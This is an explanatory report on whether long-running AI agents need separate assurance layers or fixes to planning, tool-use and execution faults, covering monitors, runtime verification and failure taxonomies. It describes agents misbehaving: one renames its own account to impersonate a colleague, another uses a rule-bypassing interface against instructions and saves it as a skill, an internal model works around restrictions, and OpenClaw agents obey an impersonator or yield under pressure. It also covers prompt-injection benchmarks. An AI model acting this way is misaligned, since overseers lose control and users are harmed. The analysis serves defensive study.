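# Do long-running AI agents need new assurance machinery, or are their failures known problems of planning, tool use and execution?

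## What is a long-running agent, and what exactly is in dispute?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions that other software carries out. The model might run a command, open a web page, edit a file or message a colleague, then read the result and choose its next action. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after each reply, an agent can continue like this for hours or days with nobody watching. The best-known examples are coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Others do research, analyse data or operate office software.

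*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which draws on a survey of 1,547 papers, describes failures typical of long runs: agents lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal. Engineers and researchers disagree about how to fix these failures. The separate-layer view holds that long-running agents fail in ways that only show over a whole run, so they need their own assurance machinery. Assurance means the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably, together with the mechanisms that keep the argument true in use. The decomposition view holds that the failures break down into known faults of planning, tool use, memory and execution, which engineers should fix as such. A company persuaded by the separate-layer view would spend its budget on monitors, reviewers and undo systems around its agents, while one persuaded by the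 decomposition view would spend it on better plans, tools and tests.

### The loop and the harness

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The harness, which is the software around the model, first builds the context, the text that the model will read. This contains the request, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model then produces an action, usually a tool call such as an instruction to run the test suite. The harness checks the form of the call, and perhaps the agent's permission to make it, and executes it. The call returns an observation, in this case an error message that points to a line of code. The harness adds the observation to its record, which updates the state for the next round, and then either stops or starts that round. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) lists a final response, an achieved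 goal and a time limit as typical stop conditions.

The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. The harness supplies whatever an agent seems to remember in its fiftieth round by including it in the model's input, in full or in summary. When an agent forgets an instruction, the fault may therefore lie mostly in how the harness manages that input rather than in the model's reasoning.

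*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness, the software around it. It divides the harness into six parts: an interface that shapes what the model observes, a context manager, the control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, but they leave open how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the harness. Since the harness already includes verification, both sides agree that something outside the model should check its work. They disagree about what the checker has to examine and whether engineers already know how to build it.

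The loop's structure predates language models. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) traces it to the sense-plan-act cycle of robotics and to autonomic computing, a programme for self-managing computer systems that monitored, analysed, planned and executed in a cycle. Supporters of the decomposition view can cite this history, because fields that have run such loops for decades have also had to cope with their failures.

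### Loops that start agents

Until recently, a person typed the request that started an agent. Programmers now also write software that does this in the person's place, a practice that became known as loop engineering in mid-2026. Lulla and colleagues reconstruct its history. In July 2025, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a one-line script that repeatedly fed the same instructions to a fresh copy of a coding agent and kept all progress in files. Claude Code gained a command for recurring runs in March 2026, and Codex gained goals with machine-checkable completion conditions in April. In June, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, told an interviewer that he no longer prompted Claude and that "My job is to write loops". Addy Osmani named the practice in a blog post on 7 June.

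There are now two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The outer loop determines when an agent starts work. Macedo says its designer must write down a trigger (a person, a schedule or an event such as a failing build), a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory that survives between runs. If the result of one run doesn't affect the next, he considers the system a scheduled task rather than a loop.

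Sceptics quoted by Lulla and colleagues call loop engineering "a renamed cron job" (cron is the scheduler that Unix systems have had for decades). One commenter replied that the worker is new because it no longer behaves the same way twice and so needs guardrails. The larger dispute is also between people who emphasise the old mechanism and people who emphasise the unpredictable component inside it.

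Autonomous loops are still rare in public code. Lulla and colleagues found them in 217 of the 36,710 software repositories they searched, about 0.6%. Nearly all of the 217 stored the configuration that starts the loop, but almost none stored the state files that practitioners recommend. The count excludes private company code, where the boldest claims come from. Macedo classified fifty published loop designs by hand and found that 70% rely mainly on a deterministic check or a fixed rule to decide whether the work is done, while 22% rely on a model as judge. His catalogue shows how people design the loops they publish, so it may make the practice look better than it is. The important change for this report is that once a schedule starts the agent, there may be no one present at the start of a run, let alone in the middle, to notice that it has gone wrong or will not stop.

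### How long is long?

Chen and colleagues distinguish three things that "length" can mean for an agent, which are the number of sequential steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and the persistence of information across steps or sessions. An agent can complete a long task with a short context if its harness summarises aggressively, and a model with an enormous context may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. A step count is also not enough to show that a task is long-horizon. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note that one benchmark, a simulated vending business, uses more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) on simple decisions, while another gives agents up to eight hours of clock time on research problems. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends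 on keeping state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. A thirty-step database migration may well meet that definition, while a thousand independent lookups do not.

The same paper also distinguishes the required horizon, which is the number of steps a good solution takes, from the realized horizon, which is the number the agent took. An agent that keeps failing and retrying can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. If runs with longer realized horizons fail more often, the length may have caused the failures, or early errors may have caused both the length and the failures. Separating these explanations requires a comparison that controls for the required horizon.

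METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each agent, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's January revision of the method (METR, 2026). A further METR update, published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at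 judgment than at coding.

These figures should be treated with some caution. For the January revision, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore far easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the benchmark does. Even by Naam's account, the task horizon inside OpenAI grew between June and October, though far more slowly than forecast. A horizon at 50% success also means that half of runs at that length fail.

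### One run, from start to finish

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in a simulated software firm with a code host, a file store, a project tracker and a chat server, where language models play the colleagues. The best of twelve models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the 175 tasks. One run with a different model, Amazon Nova Pro, has since been used as an example because its log is public and Wang and colleagues went through it event by event for their study of 95 failed runs.

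The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server from it. It was logged into the chat as an administrator. Its second action in the browser opened the user administration page, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two people with that name, so the colleague it needed to ask had already been there when it made the change.

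It then guessed an address for the repository, guessed another for the company wiki and tried two web searches. All four attempts failed. Next it opened a private conversation with Mike Chen, a different colleague, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". It answered every later prompt to continue, 81 in all, by saying it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, no server running and the account still under its false name.

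Xu and colleagues reported the incident under the heading "Deceiving oneself" and described the agent as renaming another user, but the released log shows that the account was the agent's own. This is a single run by a model well behind today's best, so it can't show how often such incidents happen. It is useful because every event is on record and both views can be applied to it.

Wang and colleagues counted 98 actions by the agent, all but about seventeen of which were waiting. The two that matter most are renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, because only they changed anything outside the agent. The task needed only a handful of steps (its required horizon), and most of the steps the agent actually took (its realized horizon) were part of the failure.

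### The vocabulary, applied to the run

A run's trajectory is its full sequence of states, actions and observations, and the log of the Nova Pro run's trajectory holds 201 events. Wang and colleagues judge a trajectory against a specification with four parts: a goal, a set of conditions that must stay true, a set of authorised actions and a budget. An agent completes the task if the goal holds at the end. It completes the task within policy if it also takes only authorised actions and the conditions hold throughout. It can also terminate safely by giving up or calling for help in a way the specification allows. The Nova Pro run neither completed the task nor terminated safely.

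The same paper uses three terms from the older field of dependable computing that are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a cause, such as the agent's decision to alter the directory when it could have searched it. An error is the wrong state that a fault produces, such as an identity record that points to the wrong account or a working assumption that Alex has received a question. A failure is a visible breach of what the user asked for, here the missing repository and server. Many errors never become failures. For example, an agent that sends a malformed command, sees that it was rejected and corrects it has recovered from an error.

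A control layer is a component outside the model that can observe, block, pause or undo what the agent does. The simplest kind is a per-action check, a rule or judge that allows or blocks one action without regard to the rest of the run. For example, it can enforce "No writes to the user directory" by checking each action in isolation. But no single message breaks the rule "the agent must not repeat the same waiting message more than ten times", so a checker that sees one message at a time would pass all 81 messages. This kind of requirement is called a trajectory property, because it holds or fails for the run as a whole and can't be judged from any single action.

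### Two descriptions of the same failure

An engineer of the decomposition school would diagnose each failure in the log separately: renaming the account was a bad plan, writing to Mike Chen was a tool call with the wrong argument, the assumption that Alex had the question was a stale entry in the agent's working memory, and the endless waiting was a missing timeout. Each diagnosis comes with a remedy, and Wang and colleagues propose three of roughly this kind: a rule, fixed at the start, that excludes directory writes from a task that only needs to read; a check that the addressee matches the open conversation; and a stall rule that calls for help after a set number of identical turns.

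Someone on the separate-layer side would answer that this list is hindsight. Each step looked acceptable at the time: the chat server accepted the renaming because an administrator may rename accounts, the message was polite and well formed, and waiting for a colleague's reply is sensible the first time. Wang and colleagues write that "No single step is a familiar model error" and attribute the damage to how the steps connect. On this view, fixing the plan, the addressee and the timeout prepares a team only for a repeat of that run, and the next run will combine harmless-looking steps in a different way.

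Both descriptions fit the facts, and the proposed remedies give each view some support. The ban on directory writes can be enforced by checking a single action, and the addressee check needs little more, which fits the decomposition view. The stall rule needs the run's history, as the separate-layer view would predict, but it is also a counter with a limit, which is a very old technique in computing. No one has shown that the three remedies would have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues inferred them from the log and did not rerun the agent with them in place.

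### Three claims, not one

Part of the quarrel comes from treating three separate claims as a package.

One claim is that the kinds of fault are new. The renamed account is weak evidence for this, since people and ordinary programs also make bad plans and send things to the wrong addressee. Retries are stronger evidence. When ordinary software cannot confirm that a payment went through, it resends the identical request with the same identifying key, and the bank discards the duplicate. As Wang and colleagues note, an agent's model writes the request afresh, so the wording may differ and a key derived from the original may no longer match. Whether to call that a new fault or a variant of an old one is partly a matter of taste.

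Another claim is that the properties that matter belong to whole runs. This can be true even if every fault is of a known kind. For example, the 81 waiting turns result from an ordinary fault, a missing timeout, but inspecting any single turn would not reveal the problem.

The last claim is that the machinery needed is new. This does not follow from the claim about whole runs, as the counter example shows. It can also be true when the fault is familiar. Paying twice is an old mistake, but if the usual protection against it fails with agents, someone has to build another.

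The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest once the claims are considered separately. Defenders of separate layers can accept that the faults are not new without much loss to their case. Defenders of decomposition can accept that some requirements concern whole runs and still insist that timeouts, transactions and audits cover them. Neither side can give way on whether new machinery is needed. Sorting failures into categories helps settle whether the faults are new. Showing that whole-run properties matter requires runs in which each action passes a fair check and the outcome is still unacceptable. Only a measured comparison of the new layer with well-built versions of the old remedies, at the same cost, can show that anyone needs the new layer.

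## Why might whole runs need assurance that checks on single actions cannot give?

Supporters of a separate assurance layer argue that permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result, that an agent changes after someone has approved it, and that nobody can run enough long tests to show that failures are rare. Older work on software offers an answer to each argument, though some answers are more complete than others.

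### Permitted actions, forbidden result

*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives two hypothetical examples in which a run breaks a rule even though nobody attacks the agent and every action passes its check. In the first, a scheduling agent repeatedly moves small amounts of capacity away from a slice of a 5G network, a share of its capacity dedicated to public safety. Each move passes the local checks, but the slice then misses its required recovery time. In the second, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges. Each one is justified, but together they break the care pathway's rule on total observation time. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test anything.

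Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers under two rules: no single transfer above $1,000, and no more than $5,000 in a week. The agent makes six transfers of $900 in one week. A check on each transfer alone allows all six because each is under $1,000, but they total $5,400. Lowering the limit on single transfers wouldn't fix this, because enough transfers could break the weekly rule under any limit above zero. With a limit of $100, the agent could still exceed $5,000 on its fifty-first transfer.

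A running total can fix this. Before each transfer, a small program adds the proposed amount to the week's total and allows the payment only if the sum is at most $5,000. At the sixth transfer, it computes 4,500 + 900 = 5,400 and blocks the payment. The program still checks one action at a time, but one of its inputs now summarises the earlier actions. This is the best reply to the composition argument, because it shows that a check on each action can prevent a violation that arises only across the whole run.

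A team has to keep the running total outside the model, because a harness that summarises old context may drop earlier transfers. The total also has to cover every agent that can draw on the account, since two agents with separate totals could spend $10,000 between them. This is why Lotfi and colleagues complain that existing enforcement tools check one agent at a time. The team must also define "week". If the total resets on Monday, the agent can pay out $5,000 on Sunday night and another $5,000 the next morning, so a true seven-day limit requires a list of dated transfers. This is ordinary engineering, but the team has to know that it is needed.

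### The theory of histories

The theory behind the running total is decades old. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, distinguished two kinds of requirement on a program's execution. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. "Safety" is a technical term here and isn't limited to physical danger, so a spending limit counts as a safety property. Many requirements combine the two kinds, and the paper shows how to split them into a safety part and a liveness part.

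The distinction determines which failures a monitor can detect. Once the sixth transfer goes through, the agent has broken the weekly limit and nothing it does later can change that, so a monitor can identify the exact action that broke it. If the requirement is only that the agent eventually finishes the job, a monitor can't identify a point of failure, because an agent that has stalled for a month might still finish tomorrow. Engineers solve this by adding a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property. The office agent that sent 81 waiting messages never broke a rule of eventual completion, but it would have broken a rule to "finish or call for help within ten minutes" as soon as the ten minutes ran out.

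In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run, and introduced security automata to specify them. A security automaton checks each action before it takes effect, updates its own state and stops the program if the action would break the policy. A running total of spending is one such automaton, with the money spent so far as its state. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result as showing that monitoring can enforce only safety properties, which include access rules that depend on history.

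The field of runtime verification builds software that checks executions against formal rules. The languages used to write these rules differ in what they can express. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, a basic temporal logic can express the order of events but can't add up numbers, so a limit over a rolling window needs a richer language or a special encoding.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language-model agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which records the tool calls and results so far and checks whether adding a proposed call would break the rules. If a rule requires the agent to authenticate before it uses some tool, Agent-C catches the premature call and gives the model feedback so that it can choose a compliant one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) states the idea more generally, defining a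 policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. A check on single actions, such as ordinary access control, is the special case that ignores the path.

### What formal rules leave out

A rule that depends on earlier events can be checked only if those events were recorded, and agent logs often omit them. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran an existing monitor, MonPoly, over recorded runs from security benchmarks. One benchmark, AgentDojo, plants hostile instructions in the content that an agent reads. Another, STAC, contains 483 attack chains made of tool calls that look harmless individually. The team wrote five general rules of the form "an irreversible action requires an earlier approval". The rules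 flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo runs (29.3%). On AgentDojo's banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the benign runs, because legitimate tasks also move money.

These numbers are weaker evidence about whole-run checking than they seem. AgentDojo's logs never record an approval, so the condition "no earlier approval" was always true and the rules only spotted risky kinds of action. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts. Rules that used real history, such as where a payee's details came from, separated attacks from legitimate work better where the logs contained that information. The theory behind these checks may be old, but someone still has to build the logging they need.

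Another gap is that some rules exist only in prose. The standards for 5G networks and hospital care run to many pages, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that software which translates such documents into formal rules can't guarantee that the result is complete or faithful. Hand-written rules miss forbidden sequences that nobody foresaw. The running total works because someone had already decided that the weekly total matters. Adding another counter may therefore not always be enough, but a new monitoring layer has the same limitation unless it can detect a bad sequence without a rule.

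Some requirements also can't be checked from the log of a single run, however detailed. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file and then writes a public summary. Whether the file influenced the summary depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, which the log doesn't record.

Some requirements cannot be written down formally. For example, no list of tool calls defines "working toward an outcome the user would not approve". Kekatos and colleagues exclude policies about the meaning of free text from their method. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked around its restrictions. It proposes that overseers ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?", which only a person or another model can answer.

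However, a requirement can be hard to write as a rule even when it concerns a single action. Whether an email is insulting is hard to define formally, for example, but a judge can decide by reading that one email. The composition argument supports new machinery only where a requirement depends on history and nobody can state it as a rule. In those cases the machinery has to be a judge that reads long trajectories, and the formal tradition's guarantees don't cover that judge's verdicts.

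### Drift after approval

A company might test an agent in March, approve it and put it to work. By June the agent could have stored three months of notes, read thousands of documents and picked up new versions of its tools. Even if the model is unchanged, it now reads different input and may act differently, so the March test results describe a different system from the one the company is running.

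The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls this problem runtime assurance. Its companion report on agents makes runtime assurance one of ten principles. Under this principle, an agent's accumulated state and actions should continue to satisfy the properties that evaluators validated, even as its inputs and surroundings change. The report recommends that developers build checkpoints for rolling back the agent's memory and validate new information before it enters long-term memory. Companies that deploy agents should isolate sessions and set thresholds for intervention. Monitoring for drift should run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports.

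The contributors drew largely on what companies publish about their own practice, and they acknowledge that the evidence behind the ten principles varies in maturity. Their agreement shows that experts from rival companies and countries take drift seriously, but not how often drift causes harm. Few researchers have studied the subject. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers on validating agents and found that 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether validity lasts over time.

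Two documented cases illustrate why checking single actions may not be enough. Lotfi and colleagues describe postmark-mcp, a software package that connected agents to email. Fifteen releases behaved correctly, then a single added line copied every outgoing email to an attacker. The package reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, describes an open-source harness that let an agent save skills it had written for itself. The agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. It then saved the bypass as a reusable skill, which carried over into later episodes and was improved by later rounds of refinement. The harness's developers reported this themselves, and it was not a controlled experiment.

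Software teams can reply with methods they have long used to manage change after approval. They pin each package to a reviewed version. Pinning postmark-mcp to its fifteenth release would have kept the sixteenth out until someone had looked at it. Teams also rerun tests after every change, and they can set code-hosting sites to cancel an approval automatically when the code under review changes.

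An agent's memory fits this practice less well. Each software release has a version number, but an agent may write to its memory in every session. If each write cancelled the approval, the agent would never be approved long enough to do any work, so the team has to decide which changes matter. A note that a customer prefers invoices in euros is harmless, while a note that the finance department no longer wants to be asked about transfers is not, and the team cannot tell them apart by version number. Drift does little damage, however, to a limit that a separate program enforces. That program still stops the agent at a running total of $5,000, whatever the agent comes to believe about the finance department. The drift argument is strongest for requirements that depend on the model's own judgement.

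### Three thousand clean weeks

Suppose a team wants to show that its agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 week-long runs. It performs *n* runs and sees no failures. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would still occur 5% of the time:

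(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

For a bound of 0.001, the team needs about 3,000 clean runs (2,995 by the exact formula). At one week per run, that would take one agent more than 57 years of continuous work. If one run fails, the team needs about 4,700 runs.

Running 3,000 agents in parallel could shorten the test to a week, but most of the work would remain. The team has to supply all of them with realistic tasks, colleagues, documents and accounts, and then someone has to confirm that each run was clean. Copies that face the same situation may fail or succeed together, in which case they count for far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. The team also has to restart the count when it changes the model or when an agent's memory has changed enough. Even after 3,000 clean runs, someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely should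 give only about even odds that the next 3,000 will all be clean.

Testing actions separately lets a team use short prepared situations, but it requires as many actions as testing full runs. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions and any one of them can ruin it. For at most about one run in a thousand to fail, each action may fail only about once in a million times. By the same formula, showing this takes 3 million clean actions, as many as 3,000 full runs contain. A team could run 3,000 trials of a one-second tool call in fifty minutes, but that would be far too few. The calculation also assumes that actions fail independently, which the arguments from composition and drift both give reasons to doubt.

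The standard reply is that these problems are not unique to agents. Butler and Finelli and, separately, Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that testing cannot establish very low failure rates for ordinary software either. A common target for the most dangerous failures in aircraft systems is one per billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years, which is far longer than 3,000 run-weeks. Aircraft software is still used because its makers combine tests with evidence about the design and with measures that limit the effects of a failure.

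Part of that combination is unavailable for agents, since reviewers can't read a model's weights as they read source code. *SoK* therefore recommends runtime verification as a complement where engineers can't verify a whole system that contains a language model. They can still verify the small program that keeps the running total. Kekatos and colleagues, for instance, cross-checked their STAC results with VeriMon, a monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness. For the weekly spending limit, engineers can rely on a proof that the program blocks excess transfers and evidence that no transfer can bypass it, instead of waiting for 3,000 clean weeks. That assurance holds whatever the model does. This seems the strongest reason to put a layer outside the model, even though the layer may contain nothing new.

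### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its author starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that a reviewer can examine. For the payment agent, the main claim might be that it will never pay out more than $5,000 in a week. That claim depends on smaller claims that the program adds correctly, sees every transfer and keeps its total through a restart. A proof could support the claim about addition. To check that the program sees every transfer, the team could list every credential the agent holds and try to pay by another route. To check that the total survives a restart, the team could interrupt the program in the middle of a week.

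An assurance case answers the testing argument by combining several kinds of evidence. It also gives the team a place to record drift. If someone later gives the agent a company credit card, the claim that the program sees every transfer becomes false and the team has to revise the case. But an ordinary assurance case is a document, and it won't block the card payment. Comparing approaches, Zabolotnii notes that assurance cases organise evidence but don't decide what a running agent may do next, although some researchers have built dynamic versions that update their evidence during operation.

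It is hard to say whether assurance cases make agents fail less often. Mirto and colleagues found that the regulatory literature on agents relies mainly on assurance cases and regulatory analysis, but their survey counted publications and did not grade the evidence in them. A team can test each piece of evidence in an assurance case, but reviewers must still judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the main claim.

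### Runtime assurance contracts

Zabolotnii proposes tying the agent's permissions directly to the evidence. His runtime assurance contract specifies which actions the agent may take alone, which need review, which components may do which tasks and how much human review capacity exists. It also defines gates that return pass, fail or unknown. The agent may act only if every applicable gate passes. An unknown result blocks the action just as a failure does, even if confidence is high elsewhere. If no qualified reviewer is available in time, the agent waits or stops.

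Suppose an agent prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's drugs. The context gate fails, so the contract makes the agent fetch the list again. The supervision gate then requires a qualified clinician to review the order. An ordinary permission system might have allowed every tool call along the way. The clinician's approval applies only to the exact versions of the context, rules, component, input and output they reviewed, and it lapses if any of these change before the agent acts. The contract thus extends the lapsing approvals used by code-hosting sites to cover the information the agent relies on.

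The contract's strict rules for combining checks can't make up for a missing check, and Zabolotnii has tested it only on synthetic cases. It first let through seven of the 87 faults that he injected into coding tasks. After he improved its detectors it let through none, but he had used those same cases to improve them. A model from another vendor then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the implementation, and the contract let through 35 of the 79 faults among them. Some of these misses had an innocent explanation, such as placeholder passwords that the scanner ignores by design. Excluding those, the contract still missed 16 of 62 faults that its detectors should have caught.

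Two smaller tests bear more directly on whole runs. In 18 hand-written sequences of events, the full contract produced the intended decision every time. A version without memory, which checked only the current gates, got 12 right, and one that kept accepting approvals after the context or policy had changed got 13. Since Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected answers, this mainly confirms that the memory works as he designed it to.

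The other test used 24 new episodes of merging code into a protected branch. They contained 72 attempted actions, which two sessions of a language model had labelled in advance. This time the contract was compared with a separately written conventional program that tracked the same state, including versions, expiry dates and reviewer capacity. Both matched the labels on all 72 attempts, so the contract showed no advantage over the conventional program.

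## Can the observed failures be sorted into planning, tool-use and execution faults?

Several research teams have read through failed runs and sorted the causes into a short list. These lists are the main support for the view that the failures of long-running agents are known problems of planning, tool use and execution. Few researchers argue for that view explicitly, so readers have to infer it from the categories the teams choose and the remedies they recommend.

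### HORIZON: 1,995 failed runs in seven categories

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, HORIZON, to study where and why agents fail as tasks get longer. (This is a different team from Wang, Wen and colleagues, who analysed the office agent's log.) The agents worked in four domains, where they used websites, ran operating-system commands, queried databases and controlled two simulated robot arms. The team measured a task's length by its required horizon, the fewest actions that would complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 is eight actions long, however many the agent takes.

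The team lengthened tasks in two ways. In the operating-system and database tasks, they inserted steps that no agent could skip, such as an extra permission check. In the web and robot tasks, they joined several independent tasks into one. A task made of *s* parts then has the length

*H* = *H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₛ + *ε*,

where *H*₁ to *H*ₛ are the lengths of the parts and *ε* is the extra work of switching between them and checking that earlier results still hold. For the web and operating-system tasks, the team started only from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run, so an impossible starting task is unlikely to explain a failure on the longer version.

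The benchmark produced 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. Success fell sharply as tasks grew. The models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025 and are well behind today's best. One figure caption, however, gives the same failure counts for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The team drew up seven categories to explain the failures, using earlier research and failure mode and effects analysis, an established engineering method for listing the ways a product or process can go wrong. They marked three categories as mainly long-horizon, meaning these failures are rare in short tasks. They also applied the categories to seven incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues. The incidents involved OpenClaw, which the team describes as an email-based agent system.

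| Category | Mainly long-horizon? | What goes wrong | OpenClaw incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | No | The surroundings change, or the agent misreads whether they have changed | A cloud sync moved folders while an agent was reorganising them |
| Instruction | No | The request is unclear, or the agent grasps only part of it | An agent refused to "share" sensitive emails but agreed to "forward" them |
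| False assumption | No | The agent treats a guess as a fact | An attacker posed as the owner, and the agent ran privileged commands |
| Planning error | No | The agent chooses wrong steps, a wrong order or a wrong action | Two agents relayed messages to each other indefinitely |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Yes | The agent stops applying an earlier constraint | An agent told never to answer outside domains did so after hundreds of turns |
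| History error accumulation | Yes | An early mistake carries over into later steps | An agent gave in to a request that it had repeatedly refused |
| Memory limitation | Yes | The agent can't keep or retrieve everything it needs | Agents stored attachments and files until the mail server stopped working |

Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs to test the categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled runs at scale, and its kappa with one human annotator was 0.84 on 40 failed runs. Forty runs are only about 2% of the failures, and a kappa of 0.84 shows only that the model labels runs much as that person does. They could both be wrong about the cause.

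### How many of the failures belong to long tasks?

Wang, Bai and colleagues report that 72.5% of failures were process-level, meaning they arose while the agent was carrying out the task, and 27.5% were design-level, meaning they reflected limits in how the agent was built. The design-level share is not a measure of failures peculiar to long tasks, because it includes false assumptions, which also occur in short tasks, and excludes history error accumulation, which the team marked as mainly long-horizon.

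The 27.5% also conflicts with the paper's appendix, where design-level failures are 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's 1,145 failures and 6.6% of Claude's 850. Together that is about 294 of 1,995 failures, or 15%. History error accumulation appears only in the operating-system tasks, where it makes up 0.1% of failures, or about one run. By the appendix's figures, then, the three mainly long-horizon categories cover at most about 15% of all failures. Planning errors make up between 51% and 57%, depending on whether the total is calculated from the breakdown by domain or by model.

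Even when researchers deliberately lengthened the tasks, about 85% of the failures received labels that also apply to short tasks. This looks like strong support for the decomposition view.

The planning share is hard to interpret, however, because HORIZON has no separate category for tool use or execution. Its definition of a planning error includes syntax errors, wrong command options and other faulty actions by an agent whose overall plan was sound. Most other researchers would call these tool-use or execution faults. The large planning share may therefore result as much from the breadth of the category as from how agents fail.

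Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude instead that long-horizon failures are more than extended versions of short-horizon planning errors. They describe a "structural shift" in which planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. The shift may be real, but their figures can't establish it, because the paper reports each category's share of failures by domain and by model, not by task length. They also started from tasks that GPT-5-mini could already do, which probably left few short-task failures for comparison.

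The mix of failures also depends heavily on the model. On the operating-system tasks, 57.7% of GPT-5-mini's failures were planning errors and 24.6% were memory limitations. Claude's failures on the same kind of task were mostly environment errors (44.3%) and instruction errors (23.4%). Because two models of the same generation differ this much, the proportions may not hold for the models of late 2026.

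### What the OpenClaw labels leave out

The OpenClaw incidents all fit into the seven categories, but imperfectly. For example, Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute the mail server's failure to memory limitation, because the agents kept no record of how much they had stored. They also note that each action was valid, so this is a case of permitted actions adding up to a forbidden result, like the six supplier payments that together break a weekly limit. Calling this a memory limitation suggests giving the agents a better memory, but a storage quota on the server would have been simpler and would have worked whatever the agents remembered.

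The agent that gave in under emotional pressure is hard to classify for another reason. The paper defines history error accumulation as small early mistakes that spread through later steps, but this agent's early steps were correct refusals. Pressure from the person making the request accumulated instead, so the label fits only if "error" has a different meaning here than in the definition.

In the impersonation case, "false assumption" accurately describes the failure, since the agent mistook the attacker for its owner. But a security engineer would want to know why the system allowed privileged commands from an unverified account. That question concerns the software around the model as much as the model's beliefs.

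The mapping also gives exactly one incident for each category. This illustrates the categories well but is a weak test of them, because it doesn't show whether other OpenClaw incidents fell outside all seven. One of the seven, the cloud sync, may not be a real incident, because the paper describes it first as something that happened and then as "a conceptual illustration".

### Planning, execution and response

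Other researchers have sorted failures by the stage of work at which they occur. Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, gave 34 programming tasks to three agent frameworks, each running on GPT-4o and on the smaller GPT-4o mini. This made 204 runs, of which 104 failed. Three reviewers read the logs and arrived at 19 causes under three headings:

- Planning failures include splitting a task into the wrong steps, repeating a step that has already failed and making plans that the other agents can't carry out.
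- Execution failures include ignoring a useful tool, writing faulty code and working without a file or software package that the task needs.
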